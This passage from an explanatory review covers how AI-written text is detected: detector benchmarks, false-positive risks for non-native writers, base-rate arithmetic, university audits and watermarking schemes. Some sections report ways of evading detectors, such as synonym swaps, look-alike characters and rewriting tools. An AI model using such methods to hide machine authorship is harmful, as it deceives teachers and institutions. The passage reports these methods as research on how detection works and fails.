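| Abstracts | 15.3% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Books | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| News | 6.4% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Poetry | 1.3% | 2.5% | 13.4% |
| Recipes | 0.3% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Reddit posts | 0.0% | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| Reviews | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Average | 3.1% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Luminol-AIDetect wrongly flagged the fewest human texts as machine-written, but Binoculars missed fewer machine texts on average. Most of Luminol-AIDetect's errors on abstracts involved Cohere's family of models.

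Replacing words with synonyms weakened all three detectors. Luminol-AIDetect then missed 32% of machine texts, Binoculars 70% and Fast-DetectGPT 73%. Replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets made Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT miss 98%, while Luminol-AIDetect missed under 1%. However, the researchers edited only machine texts, and Luminol-AIDetect might also flag human texts containing such characters.

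### Classifiers that learn their own features

Researchers can also leave the choice of features to a neural network. They give it many texts labelled as human or machine, and training adjusts the network until its output matches the labels. The network can combine any patterns that help, including ones nobody has thought to measure.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes two commercial detectors. GPTZero trains its network on human writing and text from several models, and classifies texts as "AI", "mixed" or "human". Pangram trains its network on pairs of closely matched human and machine texts, so that the topic is less useful as a clue and the network has to rely more on the writing. Pangram also searches for human texts that are hard to classify correctly and adds them to the training data, a method called negative mining.

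These classifiers now tend to score highest in comparisons. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tested seven detectors on several types of text and several models. Averaged across text types and models, Pangram scored 0.982 and GPTZero 0.909, while Originality.ai, another commercial detector, and the open-source ImBD each scored 0.897. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars scored lower. The ranking was the same on a subset of texts with controlled lengths. The scores reflect accuracy at a fixed threshold, so they are more relevant to actual use than an AUC. Originality.ai found more machine text than some rivals but also flagged more human text.

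*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a smaller test of Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID and new texts from three recently released frontier models. Both detectors classified every text correctly. But zero errors in 200 human texts is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. RAID is also public, so either company could have trained its detector on its human texts.

A network can also learn features of its training data that have nothing to do with authorship. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports an F1 score of 97 out of 100 on one benchmark, but performance fell substantially when the subject area or the model changed. Detectors can easily learn to rely on differences in length, so *Detecting the Machine* (2026) matched the lengths of human and machine answers before training any detector.

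*OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) is a benchmark designed to expose such shortcuts. Detectors train on news articles written by people and by seven open models. Each test then changes one thing, using essays instead of news, larger versions of the same models, text sampled more randomly, or a model absent from the training data.

Learned features also make the result harder to explain. A GLTR user can see which words were unexpected, but a neural network's score comes from a calculation with millions of learned numbers. Radvand and colleagues report that Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector after noting that the university had no insight into how the tool worked. An accused student can't check or dispute such a score in detail, even if the detector is usually right.

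### Rankings depend on the benchmark

*A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (October 2026) tested existing detectors on 32,000 texts, with 4,000 human and 4,000 machine texts from each of four fields: scientific papers, short stories, news and restaurant-style reviews. The detectors performed only moderately well overall, and their ranking changed considerably with the field and the measure of success. Typical text length also differed between fields, so some of the apparent effect of field may come from length.

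Other comparisons disagree in the same way. Binoculars did better than Fast-DetectGPT on RAID, but *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) ranked Fast-DetectGPT fourth and Binoculars fourteenth out of 16 detectors. Pangram came third, behind an open-source classifier and the paper's own detector. A school choosing a detector would learn more from testing detectors on its own students' past essays than from these rankings.

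### What the guarantees assume

Benchmarks measure errors on texts already collected. Some researchers instead try to prove a limit on errors for future texts, but each proof depends on an assumption that a tester may not be able to check.

Radvand and colleagues test whether one particular model, A, wrote a text. They calculate the text's log-perplexity under A and the average entropy of A's predictions for each token. If A wrote the text, the two values should be close, so the test attributes the text to A when the values differ by no more than a tolerance t. The researchers prove that both types of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, using concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value.

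The limit on false positives holds only if every other source, human or machine, differs from A by a minimum amount and t is less than half of that amount. It also assumes that no token has a tiny but nonzero probability. Memorised text may well violate the assumption of a minimum difference. When A can reproduce a passage from memory, the log-perplexity and entropy are both close to zero, so the test would attribute the passage to A.

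The guarantee is also weak at ordinary lengths. For a vocabulary of K tokens and a text of N tokens, the limit on the share of A's texts that the test misses is

2 · exp[−N · (t / (c · log K))²], with c = 4√2 / log 2 ≈ 8.16

for any realistic tolerance. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a tolerance of 0.5, the limit falls to 5% only at about 115,000 tokens, the length of a book. The test performed well on much shorter texts in experiments, but there the evidence comes from the experiments and not from the proof.

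In *AdaDetectGPT*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also control the share of machine texts that a detector misses. They use a score like Fast-DetectGPT's, but first transform the log-probabilities with a function learned from human texts. A tester who has the prompt and the model that wrote the text can calculate the expected value and variance at each step. For long texts, the score then approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and a threshold of −1.645 would miss about 5% of machine texts.

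False positives are harder to limit because no formula gives the scores of human texts. An analyst needs either a sample of human writing or an assumption about how it differs from the model's.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, apply conformal prediction by scoring a sample of human texts with an existing detector and setting the threshold by rank, much like the p-value method described at the start. The method works with any detector and requires no knowledge of the model that wrote the text.

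A single threshold missed many machine texts because scores varied with length, so Zhu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, this raised the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught on their own benchmark from 70% to 84%. More ranges require more human texts, because at a limit of 0.5% the rule can't flag anything in a range with fewer than 199 human texts.

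Like that of the p-value method, the guarantee assumes that new human texts resemble the sample, and it covers only the average false positive rate across those texts. Zhu and colleagues found that thresholds set from a single source (BBC news, research abstracts or forum answers) led to more false positives on other collections than thresholds set from a wide mixture of texts.

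## The range of human writing and the risk of false accusation

A passive test assumes that human writing has a range and that a text can fall outside it. That range combines many kinds of writing. A chemistry abstract, a teenager's blog post and an exam essay by someone still learning English differ in vocabulary, mistakes and how predictable each word is, and individual writers differ within every group. An analyst who pools all their texts and sets a threshold for 1% false positives controls only the average rate across the pool, so the rate for some groups or writers can be higher.

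Suppose 95% of human texts come from one group of writers and 5% from another. If the test flags 0.5% of the larger group's texts and 10.5% of the smaller group's, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5%, or 1%. The test meets its target, but an honest writer in the smaller group is 21 times as likely to be falsely flagged as one in the larger group.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums, using a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of posts from the general ones. Among longer posts, each cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant but small. The forum is only a rough guide to whether a writer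 is autistic, which probably makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. The detector is also too old to show how current ones behave.

Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Teachers can make such accusations without a detector, so the survey doesn't measure any tool's error rate.

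### Learners' English in 2023 and 2026

The best-known evidence of a high error rate for one group is a 2023 study by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays, but they rarely flagged the American ones. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) attributes the result to the detectors' design, which penalises writers with limited linguistic resources. A learner with a small vocabulary relies on common words, which are easy for a language model to predict.

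Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words.

Van Vlasselaer, Van Droogenbroeck and Spruyt (2026), in a paper also titled *Who wrote this?*, tested four current tools on 160 long papers, including 40 theses that graduate students wrote before 2019. *A flag is not a verdict*, a training module on AI detection, notes that these students were not native speakers of English, the group supposedly at risk. Turnitin, Copyleaks and Pangram produced no false positives. GPTZero attributed 1.9% of the text to AI on average, and never more than 5% of a thesis.

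Most of these tools also missed the machine-written papers. GPT-4o's Deep Research mode had written 40 of the 160 in full. Turnitin gave 21 of them a score of 0% and reported no score for the other 19, because it withholds scores below 20%. GPTZero and Copyleaks each attributed about 14% of the text to AI, and Pangram attributed 86%. A tool that rarely flags any long paper will rarely flag a human-written one, so only Pangram's clean record on the human theses is impressive. Even that record is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 7%, because it covers only 40 theses.

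The two studies differ too much to show that detectors have become fairer. The 2023 study tested early detectors on exam essays of a few hundred words at most, while the 2026 study tested newer ones on long academic papers. Graduate students who write a thesis in English are probably also more fluent than the average TOEFL candidate.

False positive rates on the same documents can vary enormously between detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing service. For documents from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 88% for the RADAR classifier and 99.9% for GLTR. They converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and put the threshold at 0.5, so the most extreme rates may largely reflect a badly placed threshold.

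A professional editor had also corrected each document. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, another classifier, from 17% to 8%. The author and content were the same in both versions, so the changes must have come from how polished the English was.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Among essays written before ChatGPT, they found no sign that GPTZero, a current commercial detector, wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken TOEFL or a similar test, more often than others. This is better evidence of fairness than the thesis study, because the essays are closer in length to those of 2023. But GPTZero wrongly flagged under 1%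 of applicants, probably a few dozen people, so the study could have missed a moderate gap between groups.

### The Chicago audit

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, audited three commercial detectors and an open-source one at the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres. For each passage, four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) wrote a counterpart of similar content and length. The table gives the share of human passages that each detector wrongly flagged, with the shortest genres first:

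| Genre | Human passages | Average words | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram | RoBERTa (open-source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 78% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69% |
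| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 53% |

GPTZero's average over all the passages is 0.7%, less than a third of its rate for Amazon reviews. The average is low partly because half the passages are excerpts from novels.

The commercial detectors also missed few machine texts. All three missed the most among restaurant reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, where Pangram missed 2%, OriginalityAI 4.5% and GPTZero 7%. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human texts in a genre and GPTZero up to 3.3%. OriginalityAI rejected some of these passages as too short.

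These results make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre on the same passages they used to measure errors. With a single threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages, OriginalityAI 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram and GPTZero still missed less than 3% of each model's texts, but OriginalityAI missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

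At the same threshold, the RoBERTa detector flagged 95% of the human passages as machine-written. Park and colleagues also found a rate over 90% for a detector of this type, but Chambers and Kelley found a rate under 2% on Reddit posts. Genre is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the researchers may have used different versions of the detector or set it up differently.

Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate they will tolerate. An institution then sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how many machine texts the detectors miss. This allows a fair comparison of detectors whose scores mean different things. At a cap of 0.5%, Pangram's miss rate hardly changed, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI lost accuracy. Both did much better at a cap of 1%.

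The audit also tried capping wrong flags at 0.01% of human passages, and at that cap Pangram missed only about 1% of most models' texts. But one wrong flag among the collection's 1,992 human passages is already 0.05%, so meeting the cap means setting the threshold above every human passage's score. Even with no wrong flags in a sample this size, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%. The collection also contains no student essays, so a school would have to set and check the cap on its own students' writing.

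In most later audits, the leading detectors rarely flagged older human texts. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 research abstracts from 2013–15. Wageningen University tested Turnitin and reports in *AI Detection with Turnitin* that about 1.5% of human samples scored above 20%, the level at which Turnitin starts reporting a score. Turnitin says it keeps false positives under 1%.

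Less well-known tools can do much worse than the three commercial detectors tested in Chicago, which wrongly flagged no more than 0.5% of excerpts from older novels. The journalist Lelong reports in the Belgian newspaper *De Morgen* that one detector attributed 44% of the opening pages of *Moby-Dick* to AI assistance.

### One writer's own range

An examiner can also compare a text with the same person's earlier work. Suppose human texts average 10 on some detector's scale. Writers' averages vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and each writer's texts vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 1. Across all human texts, the standard deviation is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16.

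A text that scores 14 is unremarkable, since about 10% of human texts score at least as high. But if the writer's five earlier essays averaged 8, the new one is 6 points higher, or about 5.5 standard deviations after allowing for the uncertainty in an average of only five essays. For a writer who usually scores 14, the same text would be ordinary. Comparing a text with the writer's own range can therefore reveal a change that comparison with the population would miss, and it protects people whose normal style is unusual.

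Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) oppose such comparisons in *Heads we win, tails you lose*. They argue that writing changes with feedback, knowledge of the subject, the type of assignment and stress or illness, and that staff who already suspect a student will notice the differences and ignore the similarities. In the example, if a writer's texts vary between assignments with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, a 6-point rise is only 1.8 standard deviations, which an honest writer would reach about once in 30 essays.

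A rule fixed before anyone sees the new essay would reduce the bias that Bassett and colleagues describe. It would not account for natural change in a student's writing, because a handful of earlier essays can't show how much that writing varies. An unusual score would show only that the new essay differs from the old ones, and the cause could be a language model, a tutor or a better understanding of the subject. If the student used a model for the earlier essays too, the comparison might show no difference.

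### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate test can be wrong about a large share of the texts it flags if few of the texts it checks are machine-written. Suppose a test has 90% power and a 1% false positive rate, and 10% of the 10,000 texts it checks are machine-written. It flags 900 of the 1,000 machine texts and 90 of the 9,000 human texts, so 91% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of the texts are machine-written, it flags 90 of the 100 machine texts and 99 of the 9,900 human texts, so only 48% of its flags are correct.

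A flag from this test multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 90, which is the power divided by the false positive rate. The next table gives the share of correct flags for three false positive rates, with the power still at 90%:

| Share of texts that are machine-written | False positive rate 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% | 8% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 30% | 99.7% | 97% | 79% |

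The last column could apply to a group whose writing the reference corpus represents poorly. If 10% of the group's texts are machine-written, half of the group's flagged texts are human-written, even if a school that looks only at its overall figures believes that 91% of its flags are right.

A detector with a 1% false positive rate would be expected to wrongly flag two of 200 honest essays, and hundreds at a large university. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, an article from the British higher education think tank HEPI, reports that Vanderbilt University ran about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. If students had written all of them unaided, a 1% rate would have meant about 750 wrong flags.

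The base rate of AI writing can be high. In the 2025 applications that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero classified 29% of essays as AI-written, although the programme forbade AI writing. At that base rate, almost all of an accurate detector's flags would be correct. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. On these figures alone, a flag is more likely to be right for an international applicant. But an examiner who reasoned this way would be counting other people's behaviour against an honest applicant.

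A teacher who tests only suspicious essays also works with a higher base rate than one who tests the whole class. This helps only if the suspicion is based on something the detector doesn't measure, such as the student's inability to explain the argument. If the teacher became suspicious because of formal vocabulary, and the detector responds to the same vocabulary, the flag adds less evidence than the table suggests.

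### Forty essays by one student

A student may submit dozens of essays during a degree. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, an honest student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of being flagged at least once.

A detector's errors are not independent if it consistently mistakes some people's writing for a machine's. At the extreme, it would flag every essay by 1% of honest students and none by the others. A student's chance of at least one flag would then be 1%, instead of 33% with independent errors, but each flagged student would have 40 flags. The average is 0.4 flags per student in both cases.

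The invented scale from the previous example gives a case between these extremes. A threshold of 17.4 flags 1% of all human texts. A writer who averages 10 will practically never reach it, but one who averages 16 will exceed it in about 9% of essays. Over 40 essays, that second writer has a 97% chance of at least one flag. If every writer submitted 40 essays, about 4% of them would receive any flags, and those writers would average about nine each. A disciplinary panel might take nine flags as overwhelming proof, though the same habit of style could have caused all nine.

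The admissions data show how independent such errors are in practice. The table uses essays submitted by 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, which Isley and colleagues treat as human-written. The third column is a calculation for five essays with independent errors:

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants expected to have a flag | Applicants who had one |
|---|---|---|---|
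| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.6% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 2.8% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

The two right-hand columns are close, so the errors were nearly independent, with slight clustering under the looser definitions. The essays covered different topics, which may have reduced clustering. The 33% figure is therefore fairly realistic for a detector with a 1% error rate. At Pangram's rate of 0.1% for "AI" alone, the chance of at least one flag in 40 essays would be about 4%. If the school also counted "mixed", the chance would be 68%.

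Extra text left in a document can cause classification errors. Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and formatting code from the applications before their final analysis. This changed the classification of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A teacher who uploads a whole document, including the assignment question, could therefore get a flag that the student's own words would not have caused.

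### How the human range moves

Auditors prefer texts from before ChatGPT because people almost certainly wrote them. Bassett and colleagues object that students now read a lot of machine-written text and may write differently as a result, so old essays can't show how often a detector would flag an honest student today.

Speech offers the clearest evidence that people adopt models' words, because nobody can paste a model's text into an unscripted conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed podcasts that a classifier had identified as spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they found other words whose combined use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release, and used these to estimate how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT.

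Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. "Delve" later fell to 15% below the predicted level, after ChatGPT's free version had switched to a newer model and the word had become widely known as a sign of AI. Human usage can evidently become more like that of the models and then less like it.

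Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, compared with 23% for the alternative. The experiment shows that people pick up a chatbot's words, but not that they keep them for longer than a few minutes.

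*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but leaves the cause uncertain. Models may have amplified words that were already becoming popular, and nobody can observe how people would have spoken without the models.

A shift of this size would matter for a test based on a few words. In the earlier example of a word that a model uses ten times as often as people do, two uses favoured the model by 41 to 1. If people's rate rose by 44%, the ratio would drop to about 20 to 1, but an analyst using an old reference corpus would still report 41 to 1.

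Written text has changed more, but it is hard to separate people's new writing habits from direct use of models. Miletić and Falk compared computational linguistics papers from before and after ChatGPT's release and found that 13% of the shared vocabulary had changed significantly in frequency, partly because of new research topics. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that AI-associated words became more common in news writing while matched ordinary words did not.

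Of the research abstracts that Karr and colleagues studied, Pangram flagged none from 2013–15 but 14.9% of those from 2023–25, and GPTZero's rate rose from zero to 8.9%. Among the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theology's traditional style can't fully explain the difference, since neither detector flagged the older theology abstracts. Theologians may use models more than chemists do, or may have adopted more of the models' style in their own writing, and the flags can't show which.

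Editing tools make the division between human and machine text less clear. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of the older abstracts, which people had written without any model. The prompt required at least some changes and asked for more than grammar corrections. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38%. GPTZero's "AI" category explicitly includes human text that a model has rewritten, so these flags are correct by GPTZero's definition. They are false positives only if the examiner wants to know who supplied the ideas.

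Replacing an outdated reference corpus with newer texts brings machine writing into it. Suppose an analyst took the 2025 admissions essays as human and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. If 29% were machine-written, the test could flag at most 1/29 of those, or about 3.4%, because only 1% of all the essays exceed the threshold.

A test calibrated on old texts will wrongly flag more people if human style has since moved towards that of the models, whereas one calibrated on new texts, some of them machine-written, will miss most machine writing. Essays written under supervision would avoid this contamination, but students write differently in an exam room than at home, so a threshold based on exam essays might not suit coursework.

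### Whether to act on a flag

Jabarian and Imas think the best detectors are accurate enough to use if an institution sets a strict cap and repeats the audit regularly. For education, they recommend a conservative cap, which would also make the detector less likely to flag students who used a model only to correct their grammar. Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, says in Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* that a result should start a conversation between teacher and student. Wageningen's procedure is similar. Teachers there can choose whether to use the detector, and those who remain suspicious refer the case to an examining board, which can arrange an oral check without access to AI.

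Bassett and colleagues think detectors should have no role in education. They argue that a doctor can check a positive screening test with a better one, but no outside evidence can conclusively show whether a student wrote an essay. Staff who search a flagged essay for em dashes or the word "delve" are not checking the result independently, because the detector may have reacted to the same features. They also do not accept a confession as proof that a detector works, since a student may confess under pressure.

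They also reject running an essay through several detectors, arguing that the tools share the same flaws. That goes a little too far. If two detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and made independent errors, both would flag an honest essay only once in 10,000 times. If half the honest essays flagged by one were also flagged by the other, both would flag one honest essay in 200. Agreement would still be stronger evidence than a single flag, but 50 times weaker than if the errors were independent.

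Karr and colleagues object that detectors penalise the wrong people. After they ran the machine-written and machine-edited abstracts through Undetectable AI, a tool that rewrites text to evade detection, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4%. A student who openly uses a model to polish an essay may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who sets out to cheat. Results depend on the evasion tool, since Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still flagged most texts rewritten by StealthGPT, a similar tool.

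Several universities have stopped using detectors. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* reports that UCLA and UC San Diego dropped Turnitin's detector in 2024, the University of Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin University in January 2026. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, advises against using detectors for assessment.

Both sides could accept the same error rates and still disagree about what a panel may conclude from a flag. Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning guilt must be more likely than innocence. With a 1% false positive rate and a 10% base rate, the probability of guilt after a flag would be 91%, which easily meets that standard. Bassett and colleagues deny that detector scores can meet it, and their case is strongest when the panel doesn't know either rate for the student in question. Neither rate can be inferred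 from a low average false positive rate in an audit of old reviews and novels.

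## How a watermark plants a testable pattern

A watermark test needs no sample of human writing, because its null hypothesis is only that the text is unrelated to a secret key. The plain hypothesis "this text has no watermark" would be harder to test, as *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) explains, because it covers every kind of human writing and the output of every unmarked model, and nobody can calculate how probable a text is under such a mixture. But suppose a key randomly puts a quarter of the vocabulary on a list, and draws a new list at each position. A writer who doesn't know the key then has a 25% chance of picking a listed word each time, whether the writer is a chemist, a learner of English or another company's model. Favoring the word "upon" doesn't change this chance, because "upon" will be on some lists and not on others.

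In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023), the tester measures how well the text fits the real key, then how well it fits random keys that the model never used. A computer can generate any number of random keys, so suppose the tester uses 999. To get the p-value, the tester counts the random keys that fit at least as well as the real one, adds one, and divides by 1,000. Zhou and colleagues use the same formula in their passive detector, but they compare the new text with human texts.

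*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) explicitly states the two remaining assumptions. The first is that the key's numbers behave like fresh random draws, which depends on the cryptography and can fail when a text repeats itself. The second is that a person's next word doesn't depend on those numbers, which is hard to doubt if the person has never seen the key.

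### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known scheme. For each new token, the software takes these steps:

1. The language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as it would without a watermark.
2. The software hashes the previous token, which means turning it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. In the private version, the hash also depends on a secret key.
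3. A random number generator starts from that number and splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share g of the tokens, and a red list.
4. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token and converts the scores into probabilities.
5. It draws the next token from those probabilities.

The tester needs neither the model nor the prompt. Each token in the finished text determines the green list for the next one, so the tester can rebuild every list and count the green tokens. With G green tokens out of T, the test statistic is

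z = (G − gT) / √(T·g·(1 − g))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number.

In the paper's example, a short passage has 28 green tokens where chance would give 9, with g = 0.25. The passage must therefore have about 36 tokens, and

z = (28 − 9) / √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 19 / 2.60 = 7.3

Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of such a surplus at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, close to the value from a normal distribution. An exact binomial calculation gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 20 billion, because the normal approximation is inaccurate so far from the mean. They suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

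A simpler version forbids red tokens altogether. With half the vocabulary on the green list, 16 tokens are enough to detect the watermark, since 16 greens out of 16 give a z of 4. But the model could not write "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was red.

Adding δ avoids this because it changes the probabilities less when one token is already much more likely than the rest. It multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If a green token and a red token each have a probability of 50%, the green one rises to 88%. If "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99%, it falls only to 93%, even when every alternative is green.

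In a test with δ = 2 and g = 0.5, the model OPT-1.3B generated 500 texts of about 200 tokens each. They averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and 98.4% of them exceeded the threshold. In most of the texts that were missed, the model had few plausible choices for the next token.

### The price of a stronger signal

The green list changes the model's probabilities, so a stronger watermark also changes the writing more. Wang and colleagues give formulas for both effects. If every choice is fairly open, the share of green tokens rises from g to

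g′ = g·e^δ / (1 + g·(e^δ − 1))

They measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the tokens that the watermarked model writes. It is zero when the watermark changes nothing. The table applies their formulas to four settings. The fourth column gives the length at which z averages 4, so about half of watermarked texts of that length would exceed the threshold.

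| Green share by chance | δ | Green share with watermark | Tokens for an average z of 4 | Distortion per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 48% | 59 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 2 | 71% | 14 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 73% | 75 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 88% | 28 | 0.33 |

With a green share of 25%, raising δ from 1 to 2 cuts the necessary length to a quarter but quadruples the distortion. At δ = 1, the smaller green list needs fewer tokens than the larger one for nearly the same distortion. In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a small green list (g = 0.1) also gave the best compromise between detection and quality.

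The formulas overestimate the share of green tokens in real text. For g = 0.5 and δ = 2 they predict 88%, but OPT-1.3B's texts had about 80%, presumably because the model often had only one likely next token.

### One list for the whole text

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) simplified the scheme by using the same green list at every position. The detector then just counts how many of a text's words are on that list. This is like counting marker words such as "delve", except that the list covers a large share of the vocabulary and the model's maker draws it at random.

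A fixed list makes the same words more frequent in every text, so someone without the key could in principle notice the pattern. With δ = 2, if the unmarked model used two synonyms equally often and only one was green, the marked model would use the green one 7.4 times as often as the other. An analyst with enough text from before and after watermarking began could find many such pairs, much as Kobak and colleagues found excess words in medical abstracts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might learn the list this way, and suggest replacing it from time to time. They accept the risk because a watermark with a fixed list survives editing better.

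Kirchenbauer's lists are harder to discover because the same word is green after some words and red after others, so its overall frequency changes little. The bias shows up in pairs of adjacent words. Any given pair is much rarer than a single word, so an analyst would need far more text to see the bias.

Zhao and colleagues also ran their detector on the TOEFL essays that passive detectors had often flagged in 2023. The essays scored well below the threshold of z = 6. The null hypothesis predicts this result, since a learner's limited vocabulary has no connection with a randomly drawn list.

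The fixed list brings back overdispersion. If "the" is green, every "the" in the text counts as green, so repetitive texts vary more around the expected count and need a higher threshold. A writer whose favourite words were green would also tend to score high in every essay.

### Aaronson's scheme

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found a way to plant a signal without changing the model's probabilities. He described it in 2022, while working at OpenAI, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The software normally uses random numbers to draw each token. Aaronson's scheme replaces them with numbers calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens, and leaves the rest of the process alone.

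An interview with the podcast AXRP (2023) gives the exact rule. For each candidate token, the key produces a number r between 0 and 1, and the model supplies a probability p. The software then chooses the token with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

An improbable token has a large exponent, which shrinks its value unless r is very close to 1. It therefore wins only rarely.

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.75 and "grey" 0.25. The exponents are 4/3 and 4. If the key produces 0.60 for "overcast" and 0.90 for "grey", the values are 0.60^(4/3) = 0.51 and 0.90⁴ = 0.66, so the software writes "grey". If the number for "grey" were 0.80, its value would be 0.41 and the software would write "overcast".

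The rule preserves the model's probabilities exactly. Call the two numbers r₁ for "overcast" and r₂ for "grey". "Overcast" wins when r₁^(4/3) is greater than r₂⁴, which is the same as r₂ being less than r₁^(1/3). Since r₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is r₁^(1/3). Averaging over all values of r₁ gives

∫₀¹ r₁^(1/3) dr₁ = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75

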